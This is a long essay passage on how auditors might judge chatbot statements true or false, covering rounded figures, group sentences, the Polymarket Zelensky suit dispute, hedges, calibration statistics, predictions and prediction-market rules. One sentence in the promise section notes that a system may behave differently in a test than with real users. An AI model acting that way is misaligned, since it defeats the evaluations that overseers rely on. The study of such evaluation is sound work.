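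People who say "5,000" usually mean a rounded number, though, and they don't say how far they have rounded it. A count of 4,970 becomes 5,000 whether rounded to the nearest hundred or the nearest thousand, 4,600 does only when rounded to the nearest thousand, and 3,500 does in neither case. If these are the only two admissible readings, the statement works like "around 2pm". A supervaluationist would call it true of 4,970, neither true nor false of 4,600, and false of 3,500. On Williamson's view, it is either true or false of 4,600, but nobody can know which. On a degree theory, it would be true of 4,600 to some intermediate degree. But these verdicts depend on leaving out the exact reading. If "exactly 5,000" is also admissible, the statement is no longer true on every reading even when the count is 4,970.

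The linguist Peter Lasersohn argued in 1999 that the literal meaning of a statement is its exact meaning. If Mary arrives a few seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false, but listeners accept it because the difference doesn't matter to them. On this account, a chatbot that rounds its figures repeatedly violates a standard of literal truth, and an auditor needs a separate rule to allow rounding.

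Automated checkers have had trouble with rounded figures. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write claims from OECD statistical tables and let it round figures so that the claims would sound natural. Two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, then compared each claim with the original numbers. Llama 3.3 frequently marked claims false if they involved any rounding, so the researchers changed the prompt to allow minor differences.

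In the published results, Llama 3.3 marked about 1 per cent of about 104,000 claims false, and Qwen3 marked about 5 per cent false. Most of Qwen3's false verdicts were again about minor rounding. The two models agreed that a claim was false only 441 times. Because both were given each claim and the relevant figures, much of their disagreement was about how much rounding to allow.

Devasier and colleagues also needed claims that were definitely false, and they made many of them by multiplying a correct figure by a factor such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2. The resulting figures are well beyond any normal rounding. Claims like these can test whether a checker notices gross errors, but not how it would judge "inflation was 3 per cent" when the published figure was 3.4.

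Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of tolerance can matter. They hid the figures in some of the claims and asked a smaller version of Qwen3 to supply them from memory. About 2 per cent of its answers were exactly right. The share counted as right rose to 14.9 per cent when the researchers accepted anything between 80 and 125 per cent of the true value, and to 36.1 per cent when they accepted anything from half to double.

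### Groups with exceptions

Some statements seem to be neither true nor false even though none of their words is a borderline case. Suppose three of the five patients in a drug trial improve, and a chatbot summarises the result as "The patients improved." This seems wrong, since two did not, but "The patients didn't improve" seems wrong too. "All the patients improved", however, is plainly false. Linguists call this the homogeneity gap, because sentences about "the patients" seem to be clearly true or clearly false only when the whole group is alike. One explanation, based on supervaluationism, is that "the patients" is undecided between "some of the patients" and "all of the patients".

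Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, tested whether language models recognise when a sentence is neither true nor false. They wrote 100 short scenarios about groups and made ten versions of each, varying whether the group was mixed or uniform and whether the sentence to be judged used "the", "all" or "some". Seven models had to answer "True", "False" or "Neither". The researchers avoided the label "Unknown" because the scenario gives all the facts.

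The models were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and on uniform groups. With mixed groups, they answered "Neither" for both the positive sentence and its negation in only 5 per cent of scenarios on average, and the best model did so in 15 per cent. They called the negated sentence, such as "The patients didn't improve", false 84 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the linguistic rule to the prompt, one model improved from 1 to 56 per cent, but Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99 per cent of scenarios, up from 54 per cent. All seven models are small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and much weaker than the best current ones, so a strong model might do better. But auditors with thousands of claims to check may well use small models because they are cheap.

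"Neither" may also not always be the right answer. People often accept a sentence about a group despite a few exceptions, and the models sometimes did too. They accepted the positive sentence in 25 per cent of cases when all but one member fitted, compared with 9 per cent when the group was about evenly divided. They also accepted sentences about actions, such as "The dogs barked", more often (23 per cent) than sentences about properties such as colour (2 per cent). An auditor therefore has to decide how many exceptions "the patients" allows, much as they have to decide how many minutes' difference "around 2pm" allows.

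If sentences like "The patients improved" are neither true nor false, the chatbot's summary of the trial is not false, and a rule against false statements would allow it. Most of the labelling schemes that auditors use have no label for such a claim. The nearest label in JSFactCheckBench is "Not enough information", but here the auditor has all the information there is.

### The president's suit

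In the summer of 2025, traders on Polymarket, a website where people buy shares in the outcomes of events, bet about $242 million on a market whose outcome depended on whether Volodymyr Zelensky's jacket and trousers were a suit. Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had worn military-style clothes since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. When a reporter at the White House asked him in February 2025 why he wasn't wearing a suit, he said he would wear one after the war. According to Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview*, the Ukrainian word he used, *kostium*, can also mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit.

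Polymarket opened a market on 17 April on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit before June, and "Yes" shares traded at about 6 cents. On 28 May he appeared in Berlin in a black jacket and black trousers, but the market resolved to "No". By then Polymarket had opened another market, on whether he would wear a suit before July. Under its rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, it would resolve to "Yes" if he was "photographed or videotaped wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. The pictures had to be authentic and released between the same dates. The rules made "a consensus of credible reporting" the resolution source but did not define "suit".

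On 24 June Zelensky arrived at the NATO summit in The Hague in what the guide describes as the same outfit he had worn in Berlin, and several news outlets called it a suit. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* quotes a BBC headline that said he had swapped military fatigues for a "black suit", and a *New York Post* headline that also called it a suit. The World, an American radio programme, reported in *Zelenskyy suits up* (2025) that he "notably was wearing a suit", and Euromaidan Press ran the headline *Trump says NATO meeting was “nice.” Zelenskyy wore a suit* (2025). Peaster's *Polymarket’s Suit Saga* (2025) adds PBS and the *New York Times* to these outlets.

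Other reporters used different words. In the Euronews article *Sharp dressed man*, Blackburn (2025) described a blazer "with military overtones" and a shirt without a tie. Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* lists Reuters among the outlets that called the outfit a suit, but the Reuters report in NDTV's *No Suit In White House, Zelensky Goes Formal For Latest Trump Meet* (2025) uses the phrase "suit-style jackets". The X account Polymarket Intel posted that the president was "in a suit". Protos calls that account official, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* describes it as community-run.

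Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to UMA, a cryptocurrency project. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and anybody who disagrees can challenge it by doing the same. People who have staked UMA's tokens then vote, and a larger stake carries more weight. The suit market went to a vote three times, and Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the results:

| Dispute | Yes | Not yet | No |
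|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | – |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% |

"Not yet" meant that Zelensky had not worn a suit so far but could still do so before the deadline. On 8 July the market resolved to "No". Traders who had bet on "Yes" were furious, and many said large token holders had rigged the result.

#### The word, the rule and the vote

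Much of the anger mixed three separate problems, one of which was the meaning of "suit". Derek Guy, a well-known writer on menswear, concluded that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people would not think of it as a suit. It was a borderline case, because it counted as a suit if a matching jacket and trousers are enough but not if a suit must also look like ordinary business dress. The facts were hardly in dispute, since everybody could see the photographs. UMA's voters could have chosen "Unknown", which would have divided the money equally, but that option received only 0.02 per cent of the vote on 4 July.

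The earlier ruling gave voters a reason to choose "No". If the Berlin outfit was not a suit in May, it was odd to call the same clothes a suit in June. Following precedent is a sensible way to draw a line in a borderline case. It makes verdicts consistent, but it doesn't show that the line was in the right place.

The wording of the reporting rule fits two readings. It could mean that the market would resolve according to what credible outlets *called* the outfit. In that case voters only had to count articles, and there was a strong case for "Yes". But "consensus" and "credible" are vague too, and somebody would have to decide whether descriptions such as "blazer" and "suit-style jackets" were enough to break a consensus. The rule could also mean that reporters supply evidence of what Zelensky wore and voters decide whether it was a suit. The headlines carry much less weight on that reading.

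The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported that the ten largest UMA voters held tokens equal to about 30 per cent of the turnout in an average vote. All UMA tokens together were worth about $95 million, much less than the amount traded on the suit market, so there was a real worry that people could buy influence over a vote and profit from the bets. The Defiant found no proof that anybody had done so, and UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied it. Even if those ten had cast 30 per cent of the vote on 4 July, all for "No", the other voters would still have favoured "No" by about 63 points to 5. But the percentages count tokens, not people, and the voters all knew about the earlier ruling, so their votes were not independent judgments about the clothes.

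A March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April was a clearer failure. It settled as "Yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. They propose a system in which voters who back a wrong outcome lose their deposits, and prove that under certain conditions nobody could profit by manipulating a vote. But they exclude markets like the one about the suit. They argue that if a question has no single correct outcome, there is no well-defined way to punish voters for getting it wrong. A regulator who wanted to fine companies for false AI statements would have the same difficulty with borderline statements.

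Suppose a chatbot asked that July what Zelensky wore to the summit had answered "a suit". An auditor relying on the BBC would have marked the answer supported, and one relying on UMA's ruling would have marked it refuted. Careful wording can prevent such disputes. Orrery's *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?* reproduces the rules of a later Polymarket market, which define a suit and tie as a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, and link to a picture of Zelensky's earlier formal military attire as an example of what doesn't count. Polymarket could write that definition because it already knew which clothes had caused the earlier dispute.

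### How differently people understand ordinary words

Many of the traders seemed honestly unable to see how anyone could disagree with them. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), by Louis Martí and colleagues, suggests why. They asked people how similar various animals were to one another and which features they had, and did the same with American politicians. They then statistically grouped people whose answers reflected the same concept. They estimated that a common noun has at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings in the population. Participants also consistently overestimated how many other people would give the same answers as they did.

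People can have different concepts of a word and still agree about the truth of most sentences containing it. Two people may differ over whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal, and still pick out the same birds as penguins at the zoo. Their verdicts are most likely to differ in borderline cases. An auditor who assumes that everybody shares their idea of a suit will not notice that a case is borderline, so they will mark the chatbot's answer plainly true or plainly false and see no reason to ask a colleague.

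## What would make a hedged or probabilistic answer false?

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may", "likely" or "some experts say". An auditor can check the claim that a talk started "around 2pm" by choosing a tolerance, because the talk started at a definite time, but many other hedged claims involve nothing so easy to measure.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain herbal tea shortens colds, and a large, careful trial finds that it makes no difference. If the chatbot answered "The tea shortens colds", the trial shows that the answer was false. The trial is much weaker evidence against most hedged or probabilistic answers.

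| Hedge | Answer | What would make it false | Does the trial show this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | The tea may shorten colds | The relevant evidence ruled it out | Only if the relevant evidence includes the trial |
| Likelihood | The tea probably shortens colds | The relevant evidence did not favour the tea | Not if earlier evidence is what counts |
| Attribution | Some experts say the tea shortens colds | Fewer than two experts say so | No |
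| Self-report | I think the tea shortens colds | The chatbot does not think so | No |
| Approximation | The tea shortens colds by about a day | The true figure is well outside what "about" allows | Yes |

Only the approximate answer is plainly false, since no reasonable tolerance for "about a day" includes zero.

An attribution such as "some experts say" is easy to confirm but hard to refute. Two experts with eccentric views are enough to make it true, but to show that it was false, an auditor would have to search everything that experts have said about the tea. If the answer names its source, the auditor can look it up. English libel law is stricter, because under its repetition rule a newspaper that reports somebody's allegation must defend the allegation itself, and proving that somebody made it is not enough.

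"I think" raises the problem of machine belief again. Evans and colleagues would normally treat the answer as a claim about the tea, just as they treat "I think the sun is bright today" as a claim about the sun.

### Whose evidence does "might" describe?

Suppose the trial appeared a week before the chatbot answered, but neither the chatbot nor the user had seen it. Philosophers disagree about whether "The tea might shorten colds" was false. Many agree that such a sentence is about a body of information and is true if that information leaves open that the tea works, but they disagree about whose information counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* covers this as one of its main questions.

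The simplest answer is that the speaker's knowledge counts. On this view the chatbot's sentence is true, because the chatbot had not seen the trial. But the auditor then has to find out what the chatbot knew, which proponents of a literal-truth standard wanted to avoid. It is also unclear whether a chatbot knows everything in its training data, or whether it knows something that a quick search would have found.

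If the truth of a "might" statement depends on the combined information of the speaker and the listener, it also depends on the user. The same sentence would be true when the chatbot says it to a patient and false when it says it to a doctor who has read the trial. Von Fintel and Gillies's account of the lost keys allows for both the speaker's own information and the combined information, but on Sackris's (2014) reading in *It Might Not Be All That Cloudy*, the speaker then asserts no single proposition. Sackris thinks the view is unworkable, and it would leave an auditor without one definite claim to check. Dowell (2011), in *A Flexible Contextualist Account of Epistemic Modals*, argues that each use of "might" concerns one body of information, which the speaker's intentions help to select. Whether a chatbot has intentions is disputed.

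Relativists think that the truth of a "might" sentence depends on the information of whoever is judging it. *Epistemic Modals in Context* (2005) is an early defence of this view, and MacFarlane (2010), in *Epistemic Modals*, compares his own version with von Fintel and Gillies's account. On this view, an auditor who has read the trial would have to mark the chatbot's sentence false, even if the trial had appeared years after the answer. According to *Eavesdropping*, expressivists think these sentences are neither true nor false and only express a state of mind, so a rule against false statements would never apply to "might" sentences.

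Knobe and Yalcin (2014) tested some of the judgments behind relativism by giving people stories in which somebody overhears a "might" claim. Their results count against the idea that competent speakers call such a claim true only if it fits what they themselves know. People who know that the tea is useless may therefore accept that a less informed speaker's claim that it might work was true. The results are a reason not to base an audit on relativism, but they don't show which of the other views the auditor should adopt.

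### Why one outcome cannot refute "70 per cent"

Numbers remove the vagueness of "probably", but a single outcome can refute a stated probability only if it is exactly 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose a chatbot looks at a photograph of a mole and says there is a 70 per cent chance it is harmless, and a biopsy then shows that it is cancerous. The chatbot may still have given the right probability, because if its 70 per cent estimates are accurate, about three in ten of the moles it gives that estimate for will be cancerous.

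Some statements that sound probabilistic are ordinary claims about frequency. "In the trial, 70 per cent of patients recovered" is false if the published figure is 60 per cent.

For other probabilities, an auditor can make an independent estimate and compare it with the AI's. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could check a claim about the weather on a particular day next year against what the weather there is usually like. They would also not count a system as negligent if it did better than its peers. If the evaluators put the probability at 40 per cent and a benchmark AI puts it at 80 per cent, a system that says 70 per cent wasn't negligent, because it is closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark is. The auditor's verdict then depends on how good the evaluators' own estimate is.

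An auditor can test a system's calibration, which is the match between its stated probabilities and how often the statements turn out to be true. The auditor collects all the statements the system gave a 70 per cent probability and counts how many were true.

A short list shows very little. If a system correctly gives ten independent statements a 70 per cent chance, six or fewer of them will be true about 35 per cent of the time. To tell a true rate of 60 per cent from a stated 70 per cent, the auditor needs many more. Statisticians usually accept a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a correct figure and want an 80 per cent chance of catching a wrong one. The number of statements required is then

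n = [(1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 172.

The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance when the true rate is 70 or 60 per cent. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk, split between rates that are too high and too low, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent chance of detection. If the 70 per cent figure is right, the auditor expects about 120 of the 172 statements to be true, and rejects the figure if 108 or fewer are. Larger errors can be detected with fewer statements. If the true rate is 50 per cent, 44 statements are enough, but if it is 65 per cent, the auditor needs 676.

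These figures depend on the statements being independent. If a chatbot takes 100 claims from the same mistaken web page, they may all be wrong, and the auditor learns little more from checking all of them than from checking one.

Even a decisive result doesn't show which statements were wrong. If only 90 of the 172 moles were harmless, the system was overconfident, but its 70 per cent may have been right for any particular mole. A rule against false statements then becomes a rule about a system's record, which is hard to apply when the system rarely gives probabilities or when a user wants to complain about one answer.

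### Which statements belong together?

The result of a calibration test depends on how the auditor groups the statements. Suppose a system gives a probability of 70 per cent to each of 100 medical claims and 100 legal claims, and 90 of the medical claims and 50 of the legal ones are true. Overall, 140 of the 200 are true, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, even though it was far too cautious about medicine and far too confident about law. Someone who used it only for legal advice could reasonably object to the combined figure.

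If the auditor splits 172 statements evenly between medicine and law, they can't reliably detect a ten-point error in either group. An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5 per cent level should also expect about one to fail even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

A company can also exploit the choice. Suppose a system gives 100 claims a probability of 70 per cent, and only 50 of them are true. If it gives the same probability to another 67 claims that are certainly true, such as that Paris is in France, 117 of the 167 claims will be true. That is almost exactly 70 per cent, although the original claims are no more reliable.

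Liu and Wang tested their training method on several sets of questions, measuring the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its claims that were correct. Training reduced the gap from 0.162 to 0.136 on FactBench, a general benchmark, but increased it from 0.124 to 0.189 on biographies. Whether the trained model is better calibrated than the original therefore depends on which questions the auditor chooses.

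### How people and models read "likely"

Chatbots say "likely" more often than "70 per cent", so the auditor first needs to turn the word into a number. In *CAPphrase* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski published the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a probability for each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the median for each phrase and the range of the middle 80 per cent of answers.

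| Phrase | Median | Range of the middle 80 per cent of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 75 | 60–85 |
| Realistic possibility | 60 | 25–80 |
| About even | 50 | 50–50 |
| May happen | 40 | 20–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 5–30 |

If 62 per cent of the claims that a chatbot calls "likely" are true, the word is about right for a reader who takes it to mean 60 per cent but badly misleading for one who takes it to mean 85 per cent. Most of the quiz-takers who gave their background were native English speakers, and they were generally highly educated, so the wider public may interpret the phrases differently.

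A regulator could publish a table that fixes the meaning of each probability term, much as it could publish a tolerance for "around". Auditors would then agree on what the terms meant, but readers might not follow the table. British officials define "realistic possibility" as a 40 to 50 per cent chance, but the median answer in Kucharski's quiz was 60 per cent (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) also notes that people often ignore such numerical guidelines.

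Models interpret probability words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, prompted 19 models to assign numbers to eleven expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. Taken together, the models ranked the words in the same order as people, and their numbers were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Some people take "possible" to mean a very small chance, while others take it to mean about half.

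Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and later asked the model what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was off by 27.7 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. An auditor who used a weak model to interpret a strong model's hedges could therefore introduce large errors before checking any facts.

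### Do models' hedges match their own uncertainty?

A hedge can also mislead about how sure the system is. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) measured this in *MetaFaith*, using 16 models and ten sets of questions. Their example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", makes one firm claim and one hedged claim. A judge model scores how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1. To estimate the tested model's real confidence, the researchers ask it the question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers agree. The final score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence.

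In an invented example, the model states the first claim with a decisiveness of 1 and the second with 0.4. All 20 new answers agree that Obama is an American politician, and 18 agree that he was born in 1961, so the confidence figures are 1 and 0.9. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The birth year is right, but the model's wording expresses much less confidence in it than the measured 0.9.

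Most models did badly on this measure, and telling them to express uncertainty helped only a little. Methods that train a model to match its confidence to its accuracy sometimes made its hedges less faithful. The measure has limits, since the judge's decisiveness scores correlated only moderately with human ratings, at about 0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

A model might use words like "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, and an auditor could then learn what the model means by them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a table of the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions. These numbers gave some indication of whether a model's answers were right, though often a weak one. They got a better indication by calculating new numbers for each model from how often its answers were correct when it used each expression. But an auditor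 can't use the same answers both to define a model's "likely" and to test it, because the model would then be calibrated by definition.

For its hedges to be checkable, a model would have to use each one to express the same confidence on new questions, and models often do not. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models on eleven sets of questions. It measured each model's average confidence when using a particular hedge, then used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the hedge again. On a 0-to-1 scale, the predictions for GPT-5 were off by 0.11 on questions of the same kind and by 0.26 on questions of a different kind. Models were fairly consistent about when to hedge, but much less consistent about which hedges expressed more confidence.

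A model can choose a miscalibrated phrase even when it is given the exact probability. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, asked nine models to describe simulated predictions with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their choices often did not follow the order of the probabilities. The subject, such as cancer or restaurants, also affected their choices. It mattered less when the models were given exact figures, but the phrases were still miscalibrated. Most of the nine models are small, so the results may understate how well the best current systems do.

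### What benchmarks do with hedges and refusals

Some factuality benchmarks avoid these questions by ignoring the hedge. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged answer is marked correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it. A wrong answer is marked incorrect even if it begins "I'm not sure, but I think". This rule stops a system from excusing its mistakes with a hedge, but it is stricter than a literal-truth standard, under which "Obama was possibly born in 1962" may not be false.

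Benchmarks differ more in how they treat refusals. In SimpleQA, a refusal lowers the share of all questions answered correctly, but not the share of attempted questions answered correctly. FActScore averages accuracy over the biographies that a system agrees to write, so a refusal does not lower its score. VeriScore sets a minimum number of supported claims, so a system loses marks if it leaves out too many doubtful ones. Liu and Wang trained their model to drop claims when its confidence was below a threshold and to print its confidence beside the rest, so readers can at least compare those numbers with the model's record later.

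Scoring rules also affect whether a system should guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can't lower the score and may raise it. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 90 per cent sure, because at 90 per cent the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. A regulator who fined companies for falsehoods but not for hedged statements would give them a similar incentive to hedge.

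### Would every answer come with a caveat?

On questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues would penalise overconfident statements and allow any that are unconfident enough. For example, they would count "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment" as negligent, but an AI could say that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment substantially in most places, if it added that many people disagree. They would even let an AI say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it added that most people, including almost every scientist, disagree.

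Evans and colleagues distinguish unconfident claims from probabilistic ones. In their example, an AI says that it has considered all the relevant evidence and that God is "exactly 72% likely to exist". This claim is probabilistic but very confident, because it implies that no further evidence would change the figure. Evaluators could call it a negligent falsehood whether they thought 72% was too high or too low. An unconfident claim encourages the listener to look elsewhere, so Evans and colleagues think that lowering a statement's confidence always makes it less likely to count as negligent.

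That seems right for a single statement to a reader who knows nothing about the system. But users learn how a system talks. If 80 per cent of the claims a chatbot makes "with very low confidence" are true, regular users will start to trust such claims. A well-informed system can also mislead by expressing doubt. If it is usually right about medicine but says it has no idea whether a standard vaccine works, users may take its doubt as evidence against the vaccine.

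The proposal also requires evaluators to decide which questions are unsettled, and people disagree about that too. A committed partisan may see the other side's objections as bad faith, and may therefore judge an answer false for presenting them as reasonable disagreement, however carefully the AI phrases it. Evans and colleagues suggest treating a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer. This is a better test than public opinion, but somebody still has to decide who has investigated thoroughly.

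If caveats protect a company from penalties, it might add them to everything. Evans and colleagues compare this to the long terms of service that almost nobody reads. But they argue that caveats in every answer would annoy users much more than terms of service, which users see only once, so developers would have a reason to build systems that avoid caveats. Users who want reliable answers would also prefer systems that use few caveats, because their plain statements have to be closer to the truth to pass an evaluation, and their occasional caveats show users which claims are unusually doubtful.

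Current models often state false claims decisively, which suggests that developers don't gain much from constant hedging. But companies now face few penalties for false statements. If a false statement about medicine could cost a company a large fine, it might accept annoying some users with hedges, particularly if its competitors faced the same fines and hedged just as much. Users might also ask another program to remove the caveats, and would then read the confident claims that the fines were meant to prevent.

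## Can a prediction be false when it is made?

Some statements don't break a rule against falsehoods, even without a hedge, because nobody can check them yet. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller on Monday, "The ferry crews will strike on Thursday." The crews vote on Wednesday night, and on Monday they are evenly split. The statement is clear, but nothing an auditor could find out on Monday would show that it is false. Philosophers call this kind of statement a future contingent, meaning that it is about something that may or may not happen and nothing has yet settled which.

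Some predictions are clearly false when they are made. Astronomers can calculate eclipses centuries ahead, so an auditor can mark "The total solar eclipse of August 2027 will fall on the 3rd" false now, because the eclipse is due on the 2nd.

### The sea battle

The problem goes back to Aristotle's *On Interpretation*. One person says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and another says that there won't. If one of them is already speaking the truth, the outcome already seems settled and there is no point in deliberating about whether to fight. Aristotle thought this absurd. On the traditional reading, which scholars dispute, he concluded that neither statement is true or false yet, although it is already certain that there either will or won't be a battle.

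One reply is that the argument confuses two claims. Necessarily, if "there will be a battle" is true, there will be a battle, but it doesn't follow that the battle itself is necessary. The statement may be true today because the admirals will choose to fight tomorrow, just as a statement about yesterday is true because of what people did yesterday. On this view, the chatbot's prediction is already true or false on Monday, but nobody can know which yet. Williamson says much the same about borderline cases of vague words, except that waiting until Friday wouldn't tell us the answer.

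Other philosophers think open predictions are neither true nor false yet. In 1920 the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave them a third value, between true and false. But in his system "The crews will strike or they won't" also gets the third value, though it seems certain. Richmond Thomason avoided this in 1970 by applying supervaluationism to the future. On this view, a prediction is true only if it comes true in every way things could still go, and false only if it comes true in none of them.

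If Thomason is right, an open prediction never breaks a rule against stating falsehoods, even if Thursday passes without a strike, because it was not false when the chatbot made it. A traveller who had cancelled the trip would find this hard to accept. MacFarlane tries to respect both reactions by making the truth of a prediction depend on when somebody assesses it, much as his account of "might" appeals to the position of whoever is judging. On his view, the chatbot's statement is neither true nor false as assessed on Monday, but false as assessed on Friday.

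| View | Verdict on Monday | Verdict on Friday, after no strike |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions are already true or false | True or false, but nobody can know which | False |
| Open predictions have no truth value yet | Neither | Neither, when the chatbot made it |
| MacFarlane | Neither | False |

An auditor could not mark the prediction false on Monday under any of these views. So a regulator who wanted a literal-truth standard to cover predictions would have to specify that auditors judge them after the event.

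### Waiting for the outcome or judging the forecast

An auditor can ask on Monday whether the chatbot had good enough grounds for its prediction. Evans and colleagues' standard allows this because evaluators can estimate before the event how likely a prediction is to be false. With the crews evenly split, an unqualified "will strike" has about an even chance of being wrong, so an evaluator could find it negligent whether or not they strike on Thursday.

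This test can give a different result from comparing the prediction with the outcome. If the crews do strike, a chatbot that was only guessing will have been right. But suppose the union had announced the strike, every newspaper had reported it, and the two sides then reached a deal at midnight on Wednesday. A chatbot that predicted the strike from the best available evidence would have been wrong.

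Auditors can agree more easily if they wait to see whether a prediction comes true, but the wait can be long. If a chatbot predicts the sea level in 2060, an auditor who waits can't help the people who rely on the prediction in the meantime, and the company behind the chatbot may not exist by then. A regulator who judges forecasts when they are made gets quick verdicts, but these depend on the evaluators' own probabilities, and two careful evaluators could easily put the chance of the same strike at 40 and 70 per cent. The regulator would also be enforcing a rule about evidence and confidence rather than truth.

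### When the prediction is a promise

Chatbots also talk about what they will do, as in "I'll remind you on Friday" or "I won't share your address with anyone." The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that making a promise is an act rather than a description, so a broken promise is not strictly a false statement. But users rely on these sentences as predictions, and they reasonably assume that the system can do what it promises.

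An auditor can check that assumption straight away. If the chatbot has no way to set a timer or start a conversation, the reminder will not come in any possible future, so even Thomason would call the sentence false on the day it was made. The auditor can establish this from the software's design, without asking whether the system was sincere.

If the system could keep the promise, whether it will is as open a question as the ferry strike. But software can be copied, so an auditor could give a hundred copies of the chatbot the address and the promise, then have a stranger ask each copy for the address. If five copies reveal it, the promise was unreliable when the chatbot made it. This evidence is imperfect, because a system may behave differently in a test than with real users.

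The auditor also has to decide what "I" refers to. The company may replace the model before Friday, or another part of its service may pass the address to an advertiser. If "I" means only the program that wrote the sentence, "I won't share your address" could be true even if the company sells the address. Most users would take the promise to cover the company too.

### Predictions written to be settled

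Prediction markets hold the largest collection of predictions written so that others could settle them. Each market has resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the prediction came true. On Polymarket, the site that hosted the market on Zelensky's suit, the rules specify a source, an end date and how to handle awkward cases. Polymarket tells traders that the outcome depends on these rules, even if the market's title suggests otherwise.

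Formal disputes over the outcomes of prediction markets are rare. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, collected 802,863 Polymarket markets that opened between January 2023 and May 2026 and had since settled. Data on disputes are available for 529,408 of them, and traders challenged the proposed outcome in 1,634 of those (0.31 per cent). But the disputed markets accounted for 5.8 per cent of the money traded in the sample. The dispute rate also depended heavily on where the answer was supposed to come from.

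| How the market settles | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| Price feed recorded on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| Official sports body | 0.15% |
| Financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The market's own description, with no outside source | 0.66% |
| No source that the researchers could identify | 1.01% |
| Whether a public figure or news outlet mentions a keyword | 1.64% |
| Entertainment trackers, such as box-office charts | 3.79% |

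The last figure is based on only 18 disputes in 475 markets. In general, traders rarely dispute a source that publishes a number, and they dispute more often when somebody has to interpret media coverage.

These raw rates also reflect differences in topic and date. After adjusting for topic and quarter, Mahrous and Di Pietro found that the odds of a dispute were about five times as high for markets with no identifiable source as for those that used an automatic feed. To study the wording of the rules, they compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23 per cent higher odds of a dispute.

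Markets whose rules mentioned any special case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among these markets, however, those that covered more special cases had fewer disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro suspect that people include special cases when they expect trouble. These results are associations, so they don't show that simpler rules would have prevented the disputes.

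#### What goes wrong

The commonest mistakes are easier to see in examples than in odds. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of how prediction markets work, list several kinds of badly written question:

- Bettors argued over the colour of the sports drink that players would tip over the winning coach at the 2014 Super Bowl, because the players did it twice with different colours.
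- A market on whether Zelensky would be *TIME*'s Person of the Year for 2022 ran into trouble when the magazine named both him and "the spirit of Ukraine".
- A market about a couple's divorce took for granted that they were married, which nobody had established.
- A market on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear site had no reliable source, because the two governments disagreed and no neutral observer could visit.

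The first three have simple remedies, such as a rule for ties or an outcome called "multiple". But clearer wording could not supply the evidence missing in the nuclear market. Rahman and colleagues suggest that market creators avoid such questions or add an outcome called "unverified".

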